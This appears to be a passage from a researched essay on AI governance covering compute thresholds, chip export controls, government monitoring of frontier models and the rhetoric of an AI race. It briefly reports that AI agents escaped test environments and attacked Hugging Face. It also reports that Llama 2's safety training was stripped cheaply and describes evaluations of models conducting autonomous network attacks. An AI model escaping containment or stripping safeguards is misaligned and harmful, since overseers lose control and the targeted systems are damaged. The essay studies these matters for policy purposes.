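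They also advise governments to control compute only where the possible harm is too great to put right afterwards, to protect sensitive information, to review the rules at least once a year, and to give legal safeguards to the people they affect. These are sensible conditions, but a government that wanted to abuse its control of compute would have little reason to follow them.

Some dangerous models may need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. A harmful biological model of similar size would fall outside a rule written for large language models, so the 2023 executive order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

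Developers who publish their models create another gap. Researchers used one graphics processor and about $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat. Meta had needed a great deal of compute to build the model, but removing its safety training took so little that a regulator watching large data centres would not have noticed.

### How a threshold ages

A compute threshold is a level of training compute above which extra rules apply. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP in California's frontier AI law and in New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Regulators can estimate training compute before anyone knows what the model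 can do.

A fixed threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, a capability that first needs *C* FLOP will need only *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. Suppose a capability needs 10²⁵ FLOP today, which is the European threshold, and algorithms become three times more efficient each year. Two years later, developers can reproduce it with 10²⁵/9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is far below the threshold.

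Threefold is close to a 2024 estimate by researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold each year. The table shows what each figure would mean for a capability that initially requires 10²⁵ FLOP.

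| Assumed rate of improvement | FLOP needed two years later |
|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months (Epoch's slow end) | About 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Threefold each year | About 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Fourfold each year (Amodei's guess) | About 6.3 × 10²³ |
| Halving every 5 months (Epoch's fast end) | About 3.6 × 10²³ |

After two years, the results from the fastest and slowest rates in the table differ by a factor of more than eight. Even that range may be too narrow, because Epoch measured how well language models predict text, and the computing power needed for a dangerous skill such as hacking could fall at a different rate. Amodei's figure is an informed guess from someone who supports strict export controls on chips.

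Growth in spending has the opposite effect, making a fixed threshold cover more models over time. If the largest training runs keep doubling in size every six months, they will grow sixteenfold in two years, and a threshold that once applied to a handful of frontier models will apply to many ordinary ones. Lawmakers who want to regulate only the frontier should therefore raise the threshold, whereas those worried about a particular dangerous capability should lower it, so a single threshold cannot serve both aims for long.

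Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will probably still need enormous amounts of compute, even if older capabilities become cheaper. A few companies would therefore be the first to develop each new dangerous capability. Society could use the time before others caught up to prepare, for example by allocating the largest clusters to people working on defences against cyberattacks and new diseases. This would work only if the defences were ready in time and scaling continued to produce the best models.

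### Four institutions that depend on access to chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025), completed in September 2024, sets out a much more specific plan. It describes four institutions that governments could build over years or decades, each offering access to advanced chips as a reward for taking part. The plan assumes that progress will keep depending on larger training runs, and Belfield says it would be much less attractive if that assumption failed.

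The first institution is national regulation based on compute. A developer would notify its government before a training run above the threshold, and might eventually need permission to start. It would have to protect the model from theft, let auditors check how it used its data centres, and pass independent tests before release. Companies that refused would not be allowed to accumulate enough advanced chips for frontier training. This would be a stronger sanction than a fine, which might be small compared with the profits from a successful model, because a company could not train a frontier model without the chips.

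The second is an International AI Agency, based on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The new agency would set common safety standards, check compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. It could grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes, starting with joint tests and moving on to inspections much later. Belfield notes that the IAEA took thirteen years to agree its model arrangement for inspections. Members would get access to chips once the third institution was in place.

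Critics of this comparison object that AI is software, which inspectors cannot find with a radiation detector. Belfield answers that although a finished model is intangible, training one requires a huge, expensive building full of chips. His answer holds only until training ends, because inspectors then have to worry about copies of the model, and uranium cannot be copied.

The third institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT stops its members from exporting nuclear material to countries without IAEA safeguards. Members of the Secure Chips Agreement would likewise refuse to export large quantities of advanced AI chips to any country that did not meet the new agency's standards. Importers would have a continuing reason to comply, because stockpiled chips soon become outdated. The agreement would need only a few members at first, since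 the essential suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

To enforce it, governments would give each chip a unique identity and record every transfer. Belfield thinks a basic register would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits would look for missing chips. Later chips could also help prove where they are. A trusted computer would send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a chip moved from Germany to China could not answer a computer in Germany as quickly as before.

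The last institution is a joint project between the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies to train frontier models. Belfield estimated that a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP might be possible by 2030, using tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Sharing that cost would be one reason for allies to join, and access to chips would be the main incentive for private developers. Manufacturers would offer the newest chips to the project first, perhaps exclusively, and companies outside it could buy them only after the project moved on to the next generation.

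Belfield compared this project with a purely private and a purely American one on seven criteria. He ranked it first for legitimacy, safety, reducing rivalry, keeping the peace and preventing misuse, second for security and last for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and some look generous, because allies would probably have a right to be consulted but no vote, and the number of frontier projects in the West could fall from about four to one. He acknowledges this concentration of power and wants oversight by Congress and the courts.

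China is the most serious difficulty for the plan as a whole. Belfield thinks the inspection agency would more likely consist of American allies, and he excludes China from the joint project because of the risk of espionage. He presents the Secure Chips Agreement as a possible way for China to regain access to chips, but China would have to comply with an agency it probably could not join. The nuclear institutions he copies included the Soviet Union, America's main rival at the time. An offer of chips is a good incentive for Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, but it does little to influence a country that does not expect to receive them.

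### Export controls on chips

The United States had already begun to withhold chips for a different reason, its strategic rivalry with China. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The rules also apply to many foreign companies, because their products depend on American technology. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and the government lowered the limits in 2023. Later rules added many more Chinese companies to a blacklist. Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential manufacturing equipment, adopted their own controls.

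The policy has changed direction several times since. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework would have extended controls on AI chips to most of the world, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. In April 2025 Washington banned exports of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China, then reversed the ban a few months later. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Even so, Nvidia assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its August 2026 forecast, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*.

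Researchers disagree about what the controls have achieved. Belfield judged them mostly successful at limiting China's access to advanced chips, with relatively little smuggling. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in his 2025 Cairo Review essay *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He cited the strong models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in late 2024 and early 2025, and Huawei's efforts to build a complete Chinese supply chain.

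Belfield and Triolo are partly measuring different things. China can be short of chips and still produce good models, since its researchers can make their algorithms more efficient. Jack Clark of Anthropic said in 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited compute, which suggests that the controls have some effect. But Anthropic favours the controls, and nobody knows what Chinese developers would have built with unrestricted access to chips.

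### Did the idea make rivalry worse?

Triolo's larger objection is to compute governance itself. In his account, people worried about AI safety developed the idea of restricting hardware to prevent misuse by criminals and terrorists. Officials in Washington then combined it with an older interest in "choke point technologies", which a country can use to block a rival, and applied it to China. He names the 2018 report on malicious use among the works that drew attention to compute.

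He thinks the results have been terrible. He puts the cost to chip companies at hundreds of billions of dollars, though he does not show how he calculated it. China has retaliated with restrictions on rare earths and other minerals. Above all, he argues that the controls have blocked agreement on AI safety, which cannot work without China, and have made a conflict over Taiwan more likely. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to AGI with chips from Taiwan, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not.

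It is hard to blame the Cambridge papers directly, because Belfield and Hua wrote about competition law two months before the first controls, and the longer paper by Sastry and colleagues came sixteen months after them. Triolo assigns much of the responsibility to officials and Washington think tanks. His criticism applies better to Belfield's 2025 plan, which builds on the export controls and recommends strengthening them so that the allies can later use their control of chips for other purposes. By then, Belfield could see how China had reacted. He answers that the controls would continue anyway because both American parties strongly supported them, and that his agreement would at least give them an end point.

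A better defence is that compute can be monitored without denying it to anyone. Two countries that wanted to limit dangerous training runs would each need to know that the other was keeping its word. Without that knowledge, fear alone can keep them racing. In the Cold War, American politicians demanded more missiles to counter a Soviet lead, the "missile gap", that did not exist. Sastry and colleagues think reliable information about compute could prevent similar mistakes, although they accept that it might in some cases encourage a country to race harder.

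If two countries agreed to report every training run above a certain size, verification could start with things that are easy to observe. Satellite images and power consumption would reveal most large data centres. Inspectors could then check each centre's network traffic, because a cluster that serves customers needs constant internet traffic, while a cluster in training mostly reads data stored on site and exchanges it between its own chips.

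Cheating would still be possible, so researchers want the chips themselves to provide evidence. A chip could keep a tamper-resistant log of its work, which its owner would later show to an inspector. A developer could use a technique called proof-of-learning to show how much compute a training run had used. Inspectors could then check the declared runs against the data centre's capacity. Auditors could do the same with the compute measurement that Brundage and colleagues proposed.

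Both countries would also want to keep their methods secret. Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem with warheads, and engineers designed "information barriers" that confirm a warhead is genuine without revealing how it works. An equivalent for AI might show an inspector only whether a training run had complied with the rules.

Sastry and colleagues described many of these methods as nascent in 2024. In July 2026 the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* were still asking for tools to slow AI research, so they evidently did not think adequate ones existed. Location checks and chip registers look closer to practical use than proofs about the content of a training run. But they only show where the chips are, and an agreement on dangerous training would also depend on knowing what the chips are doing.

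Export controls may also make verification harder. A country that cannot buy foreign chips has a strong reason to build its own, and Sastry and colleagues warn that a separate Chinese supply chain would weaken other countries' ability to govern AI through compute. Foreign governments would have no sales records for those chips and no say in their security features. China would also have good reason to distrust an American chip that reports its location or can be shut down remotely. Governments that want to keep a verified agreement possible may therefore have to choose between restricting chip sales to hold China back and using chips to build trust.

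Triolo recommends loosening some controls, such as those on chips for running already trained models, to build confidence. He also wants developers to publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that rival countries can see what each other's models can do. That would improve transparency, but it would give up much of the control that compute offers, because anyone with enough chips to run a published model could use it or remove its safeguards.

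## Government monitoring of AI progress

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Whittlestone, then at CSER, and Clark, then at Anthropic, proposed that governments assess for themselves what AI models can do. A government that knows how many chips a data centre has may still know little about the capabilities of a model trained there.

Their argument starts with uses of AI that governments were not ready for, such as the widespread facial recognition sold by companies like Clearview AI. Deepfakes, biased software and video recommendations that radicalise viewers also caught officials off guard, although researchers had been developing the underlying techniques for well over a decade. Governments had no routine way of monitoring that research. They called in experts when a problem arose, which was slow, and companies knew far more about their own products than officials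 did, so the law lagged behind.

In other areas of policy, officials have regular figures to consult, so a central bank can check the rate of inflation without convening a panel each time. Whittlestone and Clark wanted similar figures for AI, which meant both measurement (gathering information that reduces uncertainty) and monitoring (repeating the measurement to track changes). If officials saw that AI tools for attacking computers were improving faster than tools for defending them, for example, they could put more money into defence.

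They also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would sell harmful products that officials had no tools to deal with, and surprised legislators would write hurried laws. Industry would fund its own measurement schemes, which would serve commercial interests.

### What governments would measure

Some of the proposed monitoring concerned products already in use. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial computer vision systems from five companies worked less consistently for some genders and skin types than for others, and IBM updated its system in response. A year later the American standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant disparities. But these were occasional audits, and companies often update their software, so a system that passes an audit may fail after an update. Whittlestone and Clark wanted continuous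 tests, perhaps with published rankings like the Energy Star labels on efficient appliances.

Governments would also follow research. They could count papers by subject, estimate the computing power behind important results, and track scores on benchmarks such as ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Comparing those scores with results on a version with unusually difficult images would show whether systems were becoming more robust as well as more accurate. Where no good test existed, as in robotics, a government could pay for one. Amazon had held an annual contest for robots that pick items off shelves, but stopped after 2017, apparently because it was disappointed with the progress.

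Finally, each government could concentrate on a few subjects that mattered to it. Britain might assess AI for medical diagnosis, since the National Health Service holds valuable data. For national security, the paper suggested monitoring software that can follow a pedestrian from one camera to the next, or that can attack other software without human help.

Whittlestone and Clark envisaged officials testing AI systems that any customer could buy. They said they were not asking for privileged access to companies' internal information, though they allowed for some confidential sharing about security threats. This limit suited AI developers, including Anthropic, which Clark had just helped to found. It would also have seriously hampered monitoring in 2026, when Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, only to selected companies.

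### Early-warning milestones

Governments cannot monitor everything, so they need a way to choose what to watch. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford, and Whittlestone proposed looking for "canaries", warning signs named after the birds that alerted coal miners to bad air. They thought surveys asking when human-level AI would arrive were of limited use, because these show that experts disagree but not why, or what would change their minds.

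Their method has three steps:

1. Experts list the milestones that might lead to some important event. The questions should fit what each person knows. A machine learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods she uses every day more reliably than she can list the steps to human-level AI.
2. The experts draw a map of the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B.
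3. They look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, and for bottlenecks, which are the only route to something important. These are the canaries.

The map below is an invented illustration, not a result from the paper. The event is an AI system breaking into a company's network and stealing its data without human help.

| Milestone | What it directly helps to unlock |
|---|---|
| Keeping track of a long task | Recovering from failed attempts; exploring an unfamiliar network; moving between computers |
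| Finding flaws in software | Exploiting those flaws |
| Exploiting flaws | Moving between computers |
| Recovering from failed attempts | The complete theft |
| Exploring an unfamiliar network | The complete theft |
| Moving between computers | The complete theft |

Keeping track of a long task has three outgoing arrows, more than anything else on the map, so it would be the first canary to watch. Exploiting flaws is a bottleneck because it is the only way on the map for an attacker to gain the access it needs to move between computers. But real attackers also steal passwords, and adding that route would remove the bottleneck. Officials who watched only for progress in exploiting flaws might miss the danger.

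Cremer and Whittlestone recognised that new research would keep changing maps of which AI advances make others possible. They preferred a low threshold for calling something a canary, or early warning sign, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed warning. They also acknowledged that a good map could help developers progress faster.

Their own examples were only sketches. For election manipulation, they supposed that voters stop talking to social media bots once they notice the bots are not human. Better language processing would then be the bottleneck, and progress in a skill such as detecting emotion in text could be a canary. For human-level AI, they used Cremer's earlier interviews with 25 experts from several disciplines but drew the arrows themselves. The three canaries they suggested were representing ideas as separate parts that can be recombined, flexible memory,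 and reasoning about things that cannot be seen, such as another person's intentions. These are hard to monitor because researchers could argue for years about whether a system has flexible memory. Officials have something they can test when the event is narrower, such as a cyberattack.

Cremer and Whittlestone wanted the public, as well as officials, to have a say in the response. A canary would also give the public a specific subject to debate, for instance through citizens' juries, while there was still time to influence it.

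### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain founded the AI Security Institute in 2023. The institute says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. Much of its published work concerns hacking, one of the skills the 2021 paper proposed that governments monitor.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a test from April 2026 called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model has to steal data from a protected database using standard hacking tools. It could process up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in each attempt.

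Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The average is useful because it shows progress before any model completes the attack. However, the network was an easy target, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences.

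A newer version of the same model did better, completing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. It also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. With so few attempts, scores at least as far apart as 3 and 6 on The Last Ones would turn up by chance about a quarter of the time even if both versions had the same true success rate. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence of improvement.

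The institute also measures the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, based on the time an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A single study in 2025 would have left ministers with a forecast that was soon far too low, which illustrates why Whittlestone and Clark wanted repeated measurement.

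But the tests are becoming too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even though the institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens on them. Without the limit, success rates are so high that the institute cannot calculate a figure. It is building harder simulations with active defences.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has gone much further than the 2021 paper proposed. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows this when a developer's documents do not show whether it is obeying the law, or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and fine a developer that refuses access.

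The detailed rules came into force on 10 August. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), access can include the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it. The Commission can ask for all the access that the developer's own employees have, and more. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing. The developer might otherwise use those logs to prepare for later tests.

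The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says that an evaluation can lead to fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover and to orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It also says that the Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions.

So far the European Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments, such as those that attacked Hugging Face. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to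 ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

There is no clear evidence that the Cambridge proposal led to either the British institute or the European powers. Whittlestone and Clark planned to discuss it with policymakers, but the Commission had already proposed the AI Act when their paper came out. Others also made similar arguments before Britain created its institute. For example, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) compared AI with other sectors that governments monitor closely.

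### Authority, access and time

Measurement achieves little if nobody can act on the results. Whittlestone and Clark worried that a government might create a measurement body with weak links to policymakers, so they advised starting with small projects that particular policymakers had asked for. The British institute has a link to policymakers through the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses on how to protect themselves. But the institute is not a regulator, and an alarming test result does not oblige a developer to delay a release.

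The Commission has that authority but may not have enough staff to use it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the Swiss think tank Pour Demain, which judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Access to models has been the more immediate problem. By May 2026 the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access, while OpenAI had offered access to one of its models, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. In June Anthropic authorised the EU's cybersecurity agency to use Mythos, but a month later the agency had not tested it because they were still negotiating the conditions. For a time the American government also banned Anthropic from giving foreigners access to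 the model, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas quiere forzar a las tecnológicas a seguir sus reglas* (2026).

The powers that began in August should help with a reluctant company. They would help less if Washington imposed another ban, since the company would have to disobey one of the two governments. Britain's position is weaker because its institute relies on cooperation. Anthropic later withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from security bodies outside the United States.

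Even with full access, regulators would know less than developers. In *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, Howell (2024) pointed out that regulated companies always know more than their overseers, and that AI developers are themselves still learning what their systems can do. Virkkunen similarly complained in November that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. This is a good reason to doubt monitoring that relies on company reports, but a weaker objection to independent tests, which can find things the developer has missed.

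Warnings may also come too late. The canary method assumes some delay between an early milestone and the danger it signals, and Cremer and Whittlestone accepted that this delay might sometimes be very short. AI models' hacking ability has improved quickly. Before April 2025, no model could complete the British institute's expert-level hacking exercises. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them and could sometimes carry out a whole simulated attack.

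A test of the most advanced model can still show in advance what will soon be widely available. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. If it stays at 4 to 7 months, defenders who read about Mythos Preview in April could expect a freely available equivalent between August and November. Those few months are enough time to install security updates, but probably not to pass a law. The Commission plans to have its own system for testing models in 2027, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is already building secure environments to test them in.

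### What only the developers measure

Outsiders can test how well a model performs a research task, but they cannot easily see how much of a company's research its models do. For example, the figure for the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes comes from Anthropic itself, and METR's review of the company's argument about automated research relied largely on material that Anthropic supplied.

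Automated research could speed up everything else that governments are trying to monitor. The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of this automation. A government would learn more from how long a typical project takes with and without AI, or how much computing power goes to experiments that no person designed. Developers could calculate such figures, but they are unlikely to publish them all voluntarily because rivals would like to see them.

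*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should pay particular attention to this kind of automation. It recommends compulsory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and protection for employees who reveal dangers. The reports would cover models before release, when a company may already be using them for its own research. The EU may not have the power to evaluate models at that stage, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they go on the market. Developers must tell the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, but this notification does not show how much work the model is doing.

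A reporting duty would also need agreed definitions. *The Closing Window* acknowledges that existing benchmarks often miss important capabilities. If each company used its own definition of automated research, a regulator could receive every report on time and still be unable to tell which company was furthest ahead.

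## The language of an AI race and the barriers to cooperation, 2018 to 2022

Governments that monitor AI progress usually want to know whether a rival is ahead. By 2017, politicians, military officers and journalists often described AI development as a race, mostly between the United States and China, that one side must win. That July, the Chinese government published an ambitious plan for AI up to 2030, and in September Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

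In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who then ran CFI and CSER, warned against describing AI development as a race. They accepted that the language reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and countries were announcing national ambitions. But they thought race language could do harm even if nobody was racing, that an actual race would do more harm, and that someone winning it could also be dangerous.

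### Talking, racing and winning

Deciding how a society should use AI takes long discussion among many groups, and someone who thinks a rival is about to win has little patience for that. If a health minister wants to spend a year consulting patients about medical AI, her opponents can accuse her of handing the lead to China. Talk of a race also encourages people to see foreign researchers as enemies. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which drew on the 2018 paper, Thilo Hagendorff complained that treating research as a fierce competition promotes "a climate of recklessness, repression, and thinking in hierarchies".

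Talk of a race may also create one. When American officials say they must beat China, Chinese officials have a reason to speed up, and the Americans can then cite the Chinese effort as proof they were right. An essay from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, quotes a concern in a 2017 Pentagon report that giving China access to the same technologies might help it become superior. Anyone who accepts that reasoning will count a shared research result as a loss. The argument that race talk creates a race is plausible, but Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh did not measure the effect. Race talk may also be mostly a symptom of a rivalry with other causes, such as the dispute over Taiwan.

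An actual race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of this, in which hostility between the racers makes the problem worse. Two teams are building a powerful AI system, and each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. If the winner's level is *s*, a disaster happens with probability 1 − *s*. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the higher value of capability minus safety wins. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and the other team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

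Suppose both teams know that one of them leads in capability by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can overtake it only by dropping its own safety below *s* − *d*. Gambling is therefore worth at most *s* − *d* to the team behind, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The team behind does not gamble as long as *s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. So the leader can set its safety level as high as *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, that gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1 and the technology stays the same, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

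These percentages depend on the model's assumptions that only one team can win and that safety always slows a team down, so they are not forecasts. Other assumptions give more complicated results. In *To regulate or not* (2019), another theoretical model, developers who ignore safety tend to win if supremacy is achievable soon. Regulation does not always help, and it can sometimes do more harm than good when supremacy is far off.

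Racing also increases the risk of conflict, because a country that expects to lose might sabotage or attack its rival while it still can. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, and that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of the technology if falling behind seemed worse. People outside the race can suffer too. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) gives the example of cyberweapons that the American government built and criminals then stole.

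If someone wins the race, power could end up with one company or state. In the extreme case, the winner would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The rest of the world would then depend on the winner's goodwill, and nobody could easily correct its mistakes. In slides from a talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) asks "What if race is won?" and whether such "unassailable leadership" is achievable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is against the interests of even the likely winner, partly because it increases many other risks.

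Verity Harding, who directs a Cambridge project on AI and geopolitics, says in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* that the race has no finish line and no point after which a country has "won". If she is right, there is less reason both to race and to fear a permanent winner. Those who believe that a decisive strategic advantage is possible have the strongest motive to race, but they should also be the most worried about who gets it.

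### Other ways to talk about AI

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to help change the race narrative. One alternative was to present AI as a shared project for the global good, for instance in medicine or work on climate change. Another was to stress cooperation on safety-critical uses. Makers of driverless cars in different countries, for example, would all benefit from sharing accident data, since a crash anywhere could turn the public against all of them.

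Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2019 slides describe the ideal as a safe, controlled "globally cooperative venture" whose benefits people everywhere expect to share. They also mention models for a joint project to develop AGI. Such a project would be much harder to arrange than sharing accident data, because countries that could cooperate on road safety might still want sole control of the most powerful systems.

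American policy has since moved the other way. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* describes how the US government titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the AI Race*. An official who sincerely believes that a hostile country is racing needs evidence about what that country is doing, and calling AI a shared project will not persuade them.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

In his 2022 essay *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield described two occasions when talented, well-meaning people mistakenly believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy.

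In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leó Szilárd, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous December. But in 1942 Germany decided against a full-scale bomb programme, while the Americans were starting the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had achieved.

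The Manhattan Project continued anyway. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left when he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. He is the only scientist known to have resigned for that reason. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the Americans tested their first bomb in July, and in August they dropped two on Japan.

The second mistake began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month later the Gaither Report, by a committee advising President Eisenhower, warned that the Soviet Union could soon have a dangerous lead in intercontinental missiles. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, also believed in the gap. But according to Belfield, the Soviet Union had decided in 1958 against a large build-up.

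American estimates of the Soviet force varied widely. Ellsberg later recalled that in August 1961 the head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers and missiles, thought the Soviet Union had 1,000 intercontinental missiles. The official intelligence estimate that June was 50 to 100 launchers. In September, after studying new satellite photographs, analysts cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. The real number was about four, and the United States had around forty, so the gap favoured the Americans. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s.

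In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, Belfield and Ruhl (2022) argue that officials, including those working on AI policy, should examine each new race claim dispassionately and allow for the biases that make people exaggerate a rival's strength. They borrow the term "suboptimal arming" from the political scientist Charles Glaser, who uses it for a build-up poorly matched to the threats a state faces.

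The cases show that even experts with access to secret information can badly misjudge a rival. They also show that a programme can outlast the fear that justified it, so checking for a race only at the start is not enough. Belfield advised scientists to make sure they are in a race, to be wary of secrecy, and not to give up their influence too easily.

Better information helped to end the missile gap. The Americans of 1957 were wrong about whether their rival was racing at all, and information about that can calm people down, although a government that learned its rival really was racing might speed up. Information has the opposite effect in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, where teams take more risks when they know their own or each other's capabilities, as the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI race* explains. The teams in the model are certainly racing, and the information shows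 them how far they must go to win.

Belfield's two cases cannot show that claims about races are usually false, because Belfield chose them for being mistaken and both concern the United States within about twenty years. One opposite case is the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to develop them, so anyone who assumed that it had stopped was wrong. Estimating how often race claims are false would require collecting many of them without knowing in advance how each turned out. Armed forces and their suppliers can get more money by exaggerating a threat, which is a reason to expect some false alarms, but nobody knows how many.

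Racing was not obviously unreasonable in 1939 either. A German bomb would have been so disastrous that even a small chance of one could justify an American project, and Belfield accepts that the early decision was defensible. By 1945 the United States also had other reasons to want the bomb, including its war with Japan. The more convincing lesson is the weaker one, that a government that starts racing because of a rival should keep checking on that rival and decide beforehand what evidence would make it stop.

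### Misunderstandings between China and the West

Checking on a rival is difficult when few people on either side can read what the other side publishes. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020) examined this problem. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Whittlestone wrote it with Yang Liu, a philosopher at Cambridge, and Yi Zeng and Zhe Liu, who worked in Beijing. The paper drew on a July 2019 workshop with participants from British, Chinese and Japanese institutions.

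*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020) argues that people overestimate how much conflicting values prevent cooperation between East Asia and the West, and underestimate the effect of misunderstandings. Some workshop participants knew of meetings about Chinese AI from which the organisers had excluded Chinese people. Race also affects how some Americans see the rivalry. In 2019 a senior State Department official described China as the first great-power competitor that is "not Caucasian", a remark the paper quotes only in a footnote. Kerry McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* argues that critics of the arms-race story have paid too little attention to its anti-Chinese racism.

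The authors gave several examples of misunderstanding:

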